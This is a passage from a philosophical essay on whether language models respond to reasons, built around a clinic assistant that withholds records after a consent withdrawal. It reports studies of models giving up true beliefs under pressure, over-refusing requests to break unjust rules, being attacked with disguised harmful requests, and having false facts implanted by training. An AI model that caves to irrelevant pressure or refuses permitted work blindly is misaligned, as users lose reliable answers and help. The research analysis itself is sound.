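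The case for denying that language models understand text rests partly on how they are trained. The training objective rewards predicting text and does not encode truth conditions, and a model trained only on text learns each word only through its relations to other words. Keshet thinks that adding images and sound has changed little, because text still dominates what such models produce. *Against Coercion* replies that this kind of criticism confuses the training objective with the mechanism it produces. The most efficient way to predict text might be to build an internal model of what the text describes. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the objective alone that a model lacks understanding, but it establishes only a possibility.

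Keshet also considers functionalism, the theory that a state is mental because of its causal role, not what it is made of. Keshet replies that equivalence in inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful for the system. But functionalists also care about the roles of internal states, so this reply addresses a weaker theory than the one many of them hold. Keshet would presumably say that the right internal roles are not enough either, but would then need to explain what else gives a state meaning for its owner. Since Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, pointing out that a network is a physical mechanism is not enough to show that its states lack this meaning.

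Even if Keshet is right that the assistant's states have only derived meaning, the state that registers the withdrawal still affects the output, and the file stays where it is whether or not anyone interprets the activations. An engineer can therefore investigate whether the refusal depended on the withdrawal even if the state means nothing to the assistant. But calling the assistant mistaken when it overlooks a letter may require that its states mean something to it.

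### Commitments

Keshet's other complaint is that models have no commitments. A model may state in one conversation that people should keep their promises, and in another produce a justification for breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

Commitment is central to the American philosopher Robert Brandom's account of thought. He holds that to judge that something is made of copper is to commit oneself to its conducting electricity and not being aluminium, and to accept that others may ask for a justification. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) retells his example of a parrot that squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot is as reliable as a human observer, but Brandom counts it as at most a measuring instrument, since nothing follows for the parrot from what it squawks. He also describes a two-year-old who announces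 that the house is on fire without grasping what she has said, and who has no thought of leaving.

Sparrow and Flenady conclude that if nobody can hold a machine responsible for its outputs, the machine cannot assert anything or give anyone a reason, and a person has to vouch for it. On their view, when the clinic's assistant writes that it can't send the file because the patient has withdrawn consent, the staff may rely on the sentence only because somebody answers for the system.

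This argument is about giving reasons, but one can respond to a reason without giving any. A horse that refuses to step onto a rotten bridge seems to be responding to the bridge's weakness, though it offers no justification. Brandom would call the refusal a response to a stimulus and reserve the word "reason" for creatures that can justify what they do. That is partly a decision about how to use the word.

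The nonverbal part of Sparrow and Flenady's argument concerns how judgment connects to action. They grant that ChatGPT could sometimes report that red things are coloured and cannot also be green, but they object that it could not stop at a red light or answer for failing to stop. Models now operate other software, and the clinic's assistant can hold back a file as well as describe the rule against sending it, so only the inability to answer for a failure remains. Since Sparrow and Flenady assume from the start that machines cannot be responsible, their argument gives no separate ground for denying that a machine can respond to reasons.

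*Asymmetric Communication* describes Brandom's account, on which commitments are social achievements that rest on people's assessments of one another, so an engineer could not discover one by examining a network. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, wants conditions an engineer could test. He agrees that a commitment is more than a disposition. Following Akeel Bilgrami, he says that a person committed to a norm is ready to criticize herself, or to accept criticism, when she falls short of it, and to try to do better. Even a disposition to acquire a disposition is not enough, since someone who could easily become hooked on social media is not thereby committed to scrolling.

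Fleig-Goldstein doubts that researchers will be able to identify beliefs inside AI systems in the foreseeable future, so he looks for a capacity that shows in behaviour, which he calls meta-reflection. A system has it with respect to some aim if it changes its strategy when its own limits change, so that it keeps performing as well as its resources allow. Suppose the engineer lets the assistant read only five pages of a sixty-page file. If it goes straight to the consent forms, it has adapted its method to protect the aim, whereas if it reads the first five pages and sends the records, it had only a habit of checking. The engineer can measure how strong the commitment is by tightening the limit until the assistant no longer adapts.

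He argues that this capacity is both necessary and sufficient for having a commitment. He takes no position on whether responsible agents also need beliefs and intentions. If they do, he thinks the capacity would show that the system has them, as a recall test shows that someone has a certain amount of memory without showing where it is in the brain. The test is attractive because an engineer can run it without first settling what a belief is. But it seems to measure how resourcefully a system pursues an aim. Bilgrami's description also includes accepting criticism, and a system might pursue an aim very resourcefully even if no criticism could change that aim.

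### Acting for reasons without mental states

Patrick Butlin argues that some machines act for reasons although they have no desires. His argument, as Semler presents it, concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns which ones bring the highest total score. Some of these systems also learn what situation each action leads to, and use this to search ahead before acting. In Semler's illustration, Brent learns that shaking one branch brings down three coconuts and shaking another brings down five. The example can be extended so that the branch with three also opens the way to a tree with ten more. A system that looked one step ahead would shake the branch with five, but one that searched further would shake the branch with three because it leads to the other tree, for a total of thirteen. Butlin holds that such facts count in favour of actions relative to the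 system's goal, and that a system that learns and uses them acts for reasons.

Semler replies that even if this is right, it does not give chatbots moral reasons. Developers train chatbots on people's rankings of answers, so a chatbot that declines to write something sexist is following the raters' preferences and acts, at best, in accordance with moral reasons. If the raters had preferred sexist answers, the chatbot would have produced them. She compares the chatbot to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

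Butlin's argument is already hard to apply to chatbots, because the separate model used in this kind of training predicts how people would rank an answer. It does not predict what situation an action will lead to, so it does not supply the searching ahead that Butlin relied on. Semler's point about the raters is also less decisive than it looks. It describes what would have happened under different training, and a person with a different upbringing might also have had different values. She answers that children later become able to reflect critically on what they were taught, while systems trained in this way do not seem to. Whether the chatbot is following its own reasons or its developers' is a separate question.

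*Against Coercion* claims that current models are somewhat responsive to reasons, citing how they handle conflicts among helpfulness, honesty and the avoidance of harm. Someone whose friend has written a mediocre novel has to compromise between being a completely honest critic and being a helpful friend. A model in the same position has to work out what honesty or harm means in that case, and *Against Coercion* argues that it could not do this without tracking what the user wants. The example suggests that several facts can jointly shape an answer. But it gives little support to the idea that one can respond to reasons without beliefs, because *Against Coercion* is functionalist and counts any state that plays the role of a belief as a belief.

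### Thermostats and smoke alarms

If registering a fact and acting on it is enough, very simple devices seem to qualify. A smoke alarm sounds when its sensor registers smoke and would have stayed silent without it. If Watkins is right that smoke is a reason for the alarm to sound, the alarm passes the test of weak responsiveness once we remove the test's mental terms. A thermostat set to 20 degrees that turns on the boiler at 18 passes too. If a theory implies that these devices respond to reasons just as the clerk does, it is probably incomplete.

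One can accept the result and say that each device responds to a single reason, or one can require more than the devices have, beginning with a wider range of reasons. An open window, an empty house and a gas leak all count against turning on the boiler, but the thermostat responds to none of them. Gudmunsen holds that a system that can respond to only one moral reason, or to very few, does not respond adequately, and suggests the performance of a typical human being as an uncontroversial standard. A wider range is not enough by itself, however, because a building with two hundred sensors and a separate rule for each is like a building with two hundred thermostats.

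A more capable system would weigh conflicting reasons. Suppose a heating controller adds three points if the house is cold, adds two if a frail person lives there, subtracts four if a window is open, and turns on the boiler if the total is above zero. In a cold house with an open window, the total is minus one and the boiler stays off. If a frail person also lives there, the total is plus one and the boiler comes on. The controller weighs reasons in a limited sense, but nobody would say it has beliefs in Davidson's sense.

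Weighing can be more sophisticated than this. If the temperature sensor sits in a draught, a low reading should stop counting as evidence of a cold house, rather than merely being outweighed, as it might be by an open window. Graff (2026), in *Decision-makers without Reasons*, denies that AI systems have motivating reasons on any of the main accounts, but develops a formal model that could handle such cases. The model gives reasons numerical values that a system can add up, and includes higher-order reasons, which bear on how other reasons count. Graff also sketches how a system could learn these values by the method used to train neural networks. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, makes the related proposal that an account of agency should include mechanisms for keeping representations consistent and behaviour unified. A controller that heated a room while the air conditioning cooled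 it would fall short on unified behaviour.

People can also correct one another by argument. Nobody can tell a thermostat that its sensor is in a draught, because it has no way of taking in the information. A staff member can tell the clinic's assistant that the withdrawal letter came from another patient with the same name. If the assistant responds to consent, it should then send the file, and refuse again if it learns that the staff member was wrong. It should not send the file just because somebody writes that the manager is in a hurry. Semler cites a 2023 experiment by Wang, Yue and Sun in which language models often dropped correct answers when users pushed back, even with invalid criticisms. Models have changed a great deal since then, but the experiment shows what to test for, which is whether a system changes its answer in response to good arguments but not bad ones.

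These additions exclude the thermostat, but they also require the assistant to have a state that evidence produces and can remove, that combines with other states, and that guides its conduct across different tasks. That is close to the usual account of what a belief does. A functionalist will say that a system with such states has beliefs, and will consider the question settled. Davidson would still require the rest of the web of beliefs, and Keshet would require that the state have meaning for the system itself. These requirements may well matter for whether a system can be mistaken or can assert something, but neither philosopher has shown that a system that failed to meet them would be worse at adjusting its conduct to reasons.

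### Responsibility as a further condition

Some people resist calling a machine reasons-responsive because they think we would then have to blame it. Semler separates agents whose actions can be wrong from agents who are accountable for them. Lennie, in Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, has a serious cognitive impairment and kills without meaning to. Semler counts his actions as wrong because he knows to some extent that he has done wrong, but she does not hold him responsible. She thinks that even wrongdoing requires mental states. A patch of ice, for example, does nothing wrong when a pedestrian slips on it and is injured.

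Semler argued in 2025 that existing AI systems have no mental states, including beliefs, yet show a rudimentary responsiveness to moral reasons. A robot vacuum cleaner avoids people, but it avoids chair legs in the same way. Chatbots are more responsive, since they detect racist language in a conversation without being asked to. She thinks the moral importance of such language is still not the reason they detect it.

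Gudmunsen nearly reverses this diagnosis, arguing that many artificial systems literally have beliefs and desires, because they have internal states with the right functions, and that a machine could in principle respond to moral reasons. In Gudmunsen's view, such systems usually lack autonomy, either because they defer to others' moral judgments or because of how their designers shaped them. Gudmunsen requires both responsiveness and the capacity to be responsible for a wide range of actions, and concludes, as Semler does, that no existing machine is a moral agent.

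Fleig-Goldstein remarks that the appropriate response to a failed thermostat is to repair it, not to condemn it. The clinic could take the same attitude to an assistant that responds to far more reasons than a thermostat does. After the assistant sends out a file it should have held back, the engineer can ask which reasons it failed to register, then retrain it, without deciding whether it deserves blame.

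## Whether language models have states that work like beliefs or intentions

So far we have assumed that the clinic's assistant has no beliefs or intentions, so that we could ask how much of the theory of reasons-responsiveness depends on them. That assumption may be false of the language models people now use. Some researchers look for beliefs in a model's activations and others in the pattern of its answers, and a system could do well on one test and badly on the other.

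### Four conditions for a belief

An economist can learn which of two events a person thinks more likely by asking the person to pick one and paying them a dollar if it happens. This does not work with a language model, which can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. But engineers can read every activation in a model, change any of them, and rerun the model from the same state. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) therefore recommends looking inside the model for a state that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses in working out what to write. The paper sets four conditions for calling such a state belief-like, and a state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

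| Condition | What it requires | Applied to "the patient has withdrawn consent" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where the model ought to be right | It differs between files with a withdrawal and files without one |
| Coherence | The state respects logic and survives rephrasing | It reverses for "the patient has not withdrawn consent" and stays the same for "the patient no longer agrees" |
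| Uniformity | One way of reading the state works across subjects | The method that works for consent also works for "the patient is allergic to penicillin" |
| Use | The model relies on the state as one relies on a belief | If an engineer reverses the state but leaves the file alone, the assistant sends the records |

The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations alone, in this case whether a sentence is true. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that did this very accurately, but none of their sentences contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had relied on something that merely accompanied truth in the original sentences. A probe for withdrawn consent could similarly detect the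 "REVOKED" stamp rather than the withdrawal, so the engineer would need some files with a withdrawal but no stamp.

Later work has been more favourable. Friedman and Duede (2026) report in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that Marks and Tegmark found that large models represent truth along a direction, a fixed combination of activations, and that changing the activations along it can make a model treat a true statement as false. Herrmann and Levinstein saw weak evidence against uniformity in this work, because the direction seemed to differ between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. Bürger and colleagues have since separated a general truth direction, which carries over to new topics, from one that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. Researchers still dispute whether models use these states as people use beliefs.

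Training can also change what a model represents as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes experiments that implanted false facts in models by training them on synthetic documents. Probes often classified the implanted falsehood as true and the original truth as false. A stricter test, which used any feature that could separate implanted statements from true ones, still classified most of the implanted statements as false. This might mean the models only partly believed them. But the feature could also be a trace of how the models learned the statements, which would be weak evidence about whether the models relied on them.

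Uniformity seems the least important of the four conditions for the clinic. Suppose the assistant has a state that accurately registers withdrawals, however patients phrase them, and reliably leads to refusals, but an engineer needs a different method to read its states about penicillin. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that such a system has beliefs in some sense. They require uniformity largely because it would let researchers read beliefs on subjects where nobody knows the right answer, and keeping a patient's records where they are doesn't depend on that.

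Friedman and Duede raise a different problem. A state might meet all four conditions without being a belief. It could be what Michael Bratman calls an acceptance, which is treating a claim as settled for practical purposes, whether or not one believes it. A clerk who can't tell whether a scrawled note withdraws consent may treat it as a withdrawal because a wrongful disclosure would be worse than a delay. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptances also vary with what is at stake. To tell them apart, an engineer could add to the file that a delay would be expensive and check whether the state changes. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can detect such differences, and they want researchers to observe behaviour in many contexts.

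### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether beliefs help predict what models do. They gave nine models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, they used sixteen separate prompts to collect three probability judgments and thirteen decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet that she has the disease.

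They then supposed that a single number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all sixteen responses. For a yes-or-no decision, their equation is

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of the degree of belief,

where log-odds are the logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability. The constants a and b are specific to the type of decision, and b must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. With invented values of 2.8 for a and 2 for b, a model that gives kidney disease a probability of 5 per cent would recommend screening about 4 per cent of the time. At 20 per cent it would do so about half the time, and at 50 per cent about 94 per cent of the time.

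After estimating the constants from some of the cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred the degree of belief in new cases from the probability judgments alone and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the responses. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, predictions remained accurate even in a subject area that was not used to estimate the constants.

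The models also differed in whether the wording of a decision mattered. Three wordings call for the same choice: an instruction to screen anyone whose probability of disease is at least one third, a bet that wins two points or loses one, and a rule that a missed case counts as twice as bad as a needless test. Weaker models often accepted the bet only at a higher degree of belief, an effect largely absent in the strongest model.

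These results are good evidence that capable models' answers are consistent with one another in the way a believer's would be. But every prompt about kidney disease named the disease. Such prompts, like the engineer's direct question about consent, can't show whether a model would register a fact that nobody had pointed out. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that the models have beliefs.

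In the same study, two models wrote five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, then gave five probability estimates after each passage. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which passage came before. The weights alone therefore do not determine what a model believes about a case, and two runs on the same patient's file may end with different degrees of belief that the patient has withdrawn consent.

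### Beliefs under pressure

People usually keep a belief until they have a reason to give it up, and they hold on especially hard to beliefs that support many others. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models do the same by trying to talk them into five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was faked, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 5. The models rejected these at first. The researchers then applied pressure without offering specific evidence for the falsehood. They appealed to friendship, told the model it was just repeating its training data, exploited its earlier concessions, and criticized its way of arguing. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgment, but not if it only admitted some uncertainty.

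All eight models from October 2025 gave way, typically within three to eight turns. Some of their eight successors, tested in February 2026, withstood the appeals to friendship and rejected the premises behind them. The researchers still got each one to give way, usually by arguing that a system that learns from data can't justify its certainty about anything.

The researchers counted a model as giving way if it did so in at least one of five runs, so the results don't show how often models give way. They also did not test people with the same conversations. They excluded openly hypothetical replies, but a model that writes "The Earth is flat" after a long plea for trust may still be playing along. A conversation does not change the model's weights, so the same model will say that the Earth is round in a new conversation.

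Sokol and colleagues' findings are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's, because a model's answers to separate prompts can fit a single degree of belief even if a long argument would shift all of them. They count against core beliefs in particular, and the assistant's belief about one patient's consent shouldn't be a core belief, since good evidence should change it. More worryingly, models tended to keep their position while they had a rebuttal and give it up when they ran out. A clerk who can't refute the argument that nobody really knows anything will still not send the file. If an assistant sends it because of that argument, it has responded to a consideration that has no bearing on whether the patient withdrew her consent.

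### Defining intention by what would make an action pointless

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) formally define the intention with which an agent acts. In its simplest version, the definition says that an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some alternative would be at least as good for the agent if that outcome were going to happen anyway. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose the money is worth 10 to him and the garage 3. Burning the garage is then worth 7 to him, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0, so he did not intend to destroy it.

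The full definition allows for people who act for several reasons at once. It compares the expected utility of the agent's actual choice with that of an alternative, but under the alternative it fixes a set of outcomes at the values the actual choice would have given them. The agent intended those outcomes if the alternative then has at least as high an expected utility as the actual choice, and no smaller set of outcomes would make this true.

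This definition depends on the agent's own model of the world, which is hard to observe in a machine. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which the experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that maximizes expected utility under every such intervention and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

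They tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, it told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the definition, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. The clinic's engineer could run a similar test by telling the assistant that the insurer's system will reject the file regardless. If the assistant then sends the file as asked, that is some evidence that it had earlier refused in order to keep the records from the insurer.

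But the added sentence may change more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have identified the instructions as being about C-4 until the user named it, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The word "C-4" could also have triggered a refusal by itself, as "shoot" can in a question about photography.

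The behavioural version also covers very simple systems. A thermostat turns on the boiler when a room is cold and leaves it off if a fire is already keeping the room warm, so it would count as intending to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their test applies to a very broad range of systems. They consider it more appropriate the more closely a system fits the model of a rational agent.

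The definition also doesn't cover plans for the future, which are central to Bratman's account of intention. Friedman and Duede discuss a study by Williams of whether anything inside language models plays the role of such plans. Williams found that some internal states represent abstract tasks, help bring about the output they represent, and can concern text at least ten tokens ahead. He was more doubtful that models commit to a plan, because when a model writing a rhyming couplet had settled on a final word, another possible rhyme still influenced the line. Friedman and Duede reply that people who commit to a plan also choose ways of carrying it out that leave a second option open.

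### How much behaviour can reveal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure goals objectively. They mainly criticise a related measure, on which a system has a goal to the extent that pursuing the goal would predict its behaviour. A mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something yellow. The assistant's refusal likewise fits the goals of protecting patients, obeying the clinic's rules and avoiding complaints. An engineer can tell these goals apart by testing further cases, such as a clinic rule that harms a patient, but finer distinctions will always remain.

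Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not tell from the weights which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence about language models, because researchers usually probe their activations rather than their weights. The problem of fine distinctions is more serious, but it also arises for people, and we don't conclude from it that there is no fact about what a person wants. To draw that conclusion about models, Rajcic and Søgaard also need the view that goals are only ways of interpreting behaviour. They accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

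Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give a mathematical version of the difficulty. They assume that an AI chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will be best, and that these predictions are correct in the environment where people have observed it. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the disease. Two internal models fit all the observations but make different predictions for patients whose blood pressure has been fixed at one level by a second drug.

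| Share of patients who do well | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Observed patients, either internal model | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| Patients on the second drug, one internal model | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| Patients on the second drug, the other internal model | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

The AI prescribes the second treatment to the observed patients whichever internal model it has, so nobody can tell from this which treatment it would choose for patients on the second drug. Bellot and colleagues show that observing an AI in more environments narrows the possibilities. They also show that if the AI learns only that something has changed, and not what, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any of them.

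These proofs assume that the AI has a model of the world, so they limit what an observer can learn about its beliefs, but they do not cast doubt on whether it has any. *General agents contain world models* (2025) supports this assumption by showing that an agent flexible enough in pursuing goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's policy with limited error. Smolin and Wilder's success in new subject areas is also compatible with Bellot and colleagues' result, because a prediction can be accurate without being guaranteed to be.

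### Three claims about the assistant

Someone who doubts that the assistant believes the patient has withdrawn consent might think it has no beliefs at all. That view is hard to reconcile with the work on truth directions unless a belief needs more than the right functional role, as Keshet and Davidson hold for different reasons. Even if they are right, the assistant could still be responsive in the sense that its refusals depend on the withdrawal, but nobody could explain those refusals by a belief and a pro attitude.

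A more moderate doubt is that the assistant has states that function only partly as beliefs. This fits the evidence about capable models best, and it implies that responsiveness will fail in different ways depending on which part of a belief's function is missing. If the state is inaccurate, or changes when a patient uses different words, the assistant will miss some withdrawals, which is a failure of receptivity. If the state is accurate but the assistant doesn't use it, that is a failure of reactivity. If the state changes under irrelevant pressure, the assistant may recognize a withdrawal at the start of a conversation but still send the records by the end.

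Others would say that "belief" is only a useful description of how the assistant behaves. They disagree with interpretationists, who think that a system has certain beliefs if and only if those beliefs predict its actions well enough. Someone who treats belief as only a useful description can still call the assistant reasons-responsive, but she can't say that a belief caused it to refuse. If "it believes the patient has withdrawn consent" merely summarizes how the assistant would respond to various requests, it doesn't identify what produced the refusal.

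## What varying the reasons shows about behaviour

The engineer does only half of a test when she deletes a withdrawal of consent from one of the clinic's files and reruns the request. She also needs to keep the withdrawal in place, change other things, and check whether the assistant's answer stays the same.

The refusal rates below are invented. They describe one assistant whose refusals vary with the withdrawal and another whose refusals vary with the "REVOKED" stamp on the clinic's withdrawal forms.

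| Contents of the file | Follows the withdrawal | Follows the stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal with a stamp | 95% | 95% |
| Withdrawal without a stamp | 93% | 6% |
| Stamp on an unrelated form, no withdrawal | 7% | 94% |
| No withdrawal and no stamp | 5% | 5% |

If the engineer takes the stamped form out of the file, both assistants drop from 95 to 5 per cent and look equally responsive. She can tell them apart only by changing the stamp and the withdrawal separately.

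### The gap between two refusal rates

Let r₁ be the share of requests that a system refuses when there is a certain reason to refuse, and r₀ the share it refuses when that reason is absent. The gap is

gap = r₁ − r₀.

A system that refuses everything, refuses nothing or flips a coin has a gap of 0. Many safety tests measure only r₁. If r₁ is 0.95, r₀ could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the gap could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.95. A high r₁ is therefore no evidence that a system responds to the reason. A very low r₁ is more informative, because the gap can't be larger than r₁.

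Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, show that the usual measure of how models handle disguised harmful requests can be badly misleading. Attackers sometimes replace the letters of a harmful request with lookalikes from other alphabets, hoping that the model can still read it but won't refuse it. Researchers who study such attacks normally send only harmful requests and count the refusals. Zhang and colleagues also disguised harmless requests on the same themes. They sent 100 requests of each kind to four small models, both in plain text and in disguise.

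| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Gap (points) | Disguised, harmful | Disguised, harmless | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

Llama would rank first on refusals of disguised harmful requests alone, but it refused disguised harmless requests just as often. Mistral's refusals of harmful requests rose from 38 to 91 per cent when the requests were disguised, which would make it seem much safer, but the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests did not grow.

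The disguised requests came inside a template that described the text as encoded. By testing ordinary text in the same template, the researchers found that the template caused the loss on two of the models and the altered letters caused it on a third. Llama kept a gap of 18 points under a different disguise, so its total loss depended on the disguise as well as the model. These are small models, and the rates are weak evidence about the largest ones, but the problem with measuring only r₁ doesn't depend on a model's size. When Zhang and colleagues tested one model at successive stages of post-training, its gap on disguised requests rose from 20 to 46 points, while its refusal rate on the harmful ones went from 99 to 94 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

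### Refusing to help break bad rules

It is fairly clear that a model should answer a harmless question, but less clear what it should do when a user actually wants to break a rule that is unjust or absurd. A just rule gives a model a reason not to help someone evade it. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested how much models' refusals depend on that reason. The paper uses "blind refusal" to mean refusing to help break a rule without regard to whether the rule is defensible.

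Researchers had a language model write 1,290 requests for help in breaking rules. About 210 were controls, in which the rule was just, came from a legitimate authority and was applied fairly. In the others, the authority had no right to impose the rule, the rule was indefensible, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. For example, a user might want to get around a housing policy that discriminates against families or a workplace rule that the employer had changed retroactively. The authorities ranged from national governments to landlords and churches.

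Each user asked for help breaking the rule, not drafting a complaint, so the model had to either help or decline. Automated checks removed cases where the user's method, such as forgery, gave the model a separate reason to refuse, and cases where a politically moderate observer would not immediately agree that the rule was unjust. The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, judged the responses without being told which model had written them. It classified each as help, a flat refusal or a deflection, meaning sympathy or general information that still left the user unable to do what they had asked about. The refusal rates include deflections.

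Two people checked 200 of the final cases, and each passed 98 per cent of them. They also classified 200 responses. Their agreement with the judge on whether a response was help, a flat refusal or a deflection was 0.89 and 0.93, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was much lower, at 0.59 and 0.51, on whether a response discussed what was wrong with the rule. The judge found such discussion too often, but when it found none, the reviewers agreed 96 per cent of the time.

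The models helped with 24.6 per cent of the requests to break bad rules and 4.2 per cent of the controls, where the rule gave them a good reason to refuse. This gap of about 20 points is evidence of some responsiveness, but the models still refused 75.4 per cent of the requests to break bad rules, so most refusals would probably have happened whether or not the rule was just. Outside the controls, the models helped most often (32.9 per cent of the time) when the authority was illegitimate, and least often (22.7 per cent) when the rule was sound but the user had a good case for an exception.

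The controls in this comparison are separate stories, not copies of the other cases with only the defect removed, so they may differ in other ways that affect refusals. The clinic's engineer can make a better comparison by using the same file twice.

### Grok 4 and the choice of measure

Grok 4 helped with 58.0 per cent of the requests to break bad rules and 33.5 per cent of the controls. Pattison and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive than other models but not more discriminating. The figures support this conclusion under some ways of comparing the two rates but not others.

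| Measure | All configurations | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with bad rules | 24.6% | 58.0% |
| Help with controls | 4.2% | 33.5% |
| Gap | 20.4 points | 24.5 points |
| Ratio of the help rates | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Ratio of the refusal rates | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Ratio of the odds of help | 7.4 | 2.7 |

Measured by the gap, Grok 4 is slightly more responsive than the models taken together. It is far less responsive by the ratio of help rates, but more responsive by the ratio of refusal rates. The odds of help are the chance of help divided by the chance of refusal. Unlike the other two ratios, the ratio of these odds gives the same result whether we count help or refusals, and it supports Pattison and colleagues' reading.

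No single measure suits every purpose. The gap is the number of additional requests out of a hundred that would get help if the rule were bad, but it has to be small for any system that rarely helps. Five configurations of GPT-5.4 helped with between 7.7 and 10.8 per cent of the requests to break bad rules, so their gaps could not have exceeded 11 points even if they had never helped with a control. The ratio of help rates measures how many times more likely a bad rule makes help, but it can be enormous for a system that helps once in a hundred cases. Both rates are needed to describe what Grok 4 does, because they show that it helps with a third of the requests to evade rules that deserve compliance.

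### Discussing a defect without acting on it

According to the judge, the models discussed whether the defect undermined the rule in 57.5 per cent of the cases with bad rules, compared with 4.5 per cent of the controls. They also discussed this in 56.5 per cent of their refusals to help break bad rules.

Out of 1,000 requests to break bad rules, the models refused 754 and discussed the defect in 575. They discussed the defect in 56.5 per cent of their refusals, or 426 requests, which leaves 149 where they discussed it and helped. Of the 425 requests without a discussion, they refused 328 and helped with 97. The models therefore helped in about 26 per cent of cases with a discussion (149 of 575) and about 23 per cent of those without one (97 of 425).

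Pattison and colleagues take this pattern to mean that the models can reason about whether a rule is legitimate but do not act on that reasoning. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the models would be failing in reactivity more than in receptivity. The three-point difference suggests that discussing the defect was only weakly related to helping.

The judge tended to count too many responses as discussing the defect, which could have hidden a larger difference, but probably not a very large one. Suppose that half of the 575 responses counted as discussions were miscounted, and that those gave help 23 per cent of the time, like the other responses without a discussion. Genuine discussions would then have led to help about 29 per cent of the time. The error matters more for the claim about receptivity, since on the same assumption the models discussed the defect in only about 29 per cent of cases.

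Pooling the models may also hide a closer connection between discussion and help within each model, since Claude and Gemini discussed the rules more consistently than the others, while Grok 4 helped most often. Responses counted as discussing the defect even if they concluded that the rule should stand. When a model's response discusses a defect, concludes that it isn't serious enough and refuses, the refusal follows the model's reasoning. That reasoning would often be poor, since the checks let through only obvious injustices, but the failure would lie in how the model weighed the defect, not in a gap between its judgment and its conduct.

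### Could the refusals be justified?

A model cannot check a user's story. The tyrannical landlord may be an ordinary landlord whose tenant wants to stop paying rent. If a model declines because it doubts the story, it is responding to a reason the researchers did not intend to vary. Claude and Gemini do often seem to consider how trustworthy the user is and what would follow from helping, according to *Blind Refusal*, a summary in the research group's newsletter, Philosophy of Computing.

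A model might also refuse because of a general policy that somebody had good reasons to adopt. A receptionist who never gives out patients' details by telephone will sometimes turn away a patient's worried daughter. The refusal does not depend on whether the caller is telling the truth, but the rule may still be sensible because the receptionist can't tell which callers are honest. A developer whose model answers millions of strangers could make a similar case for having it refuse to help people break rules.

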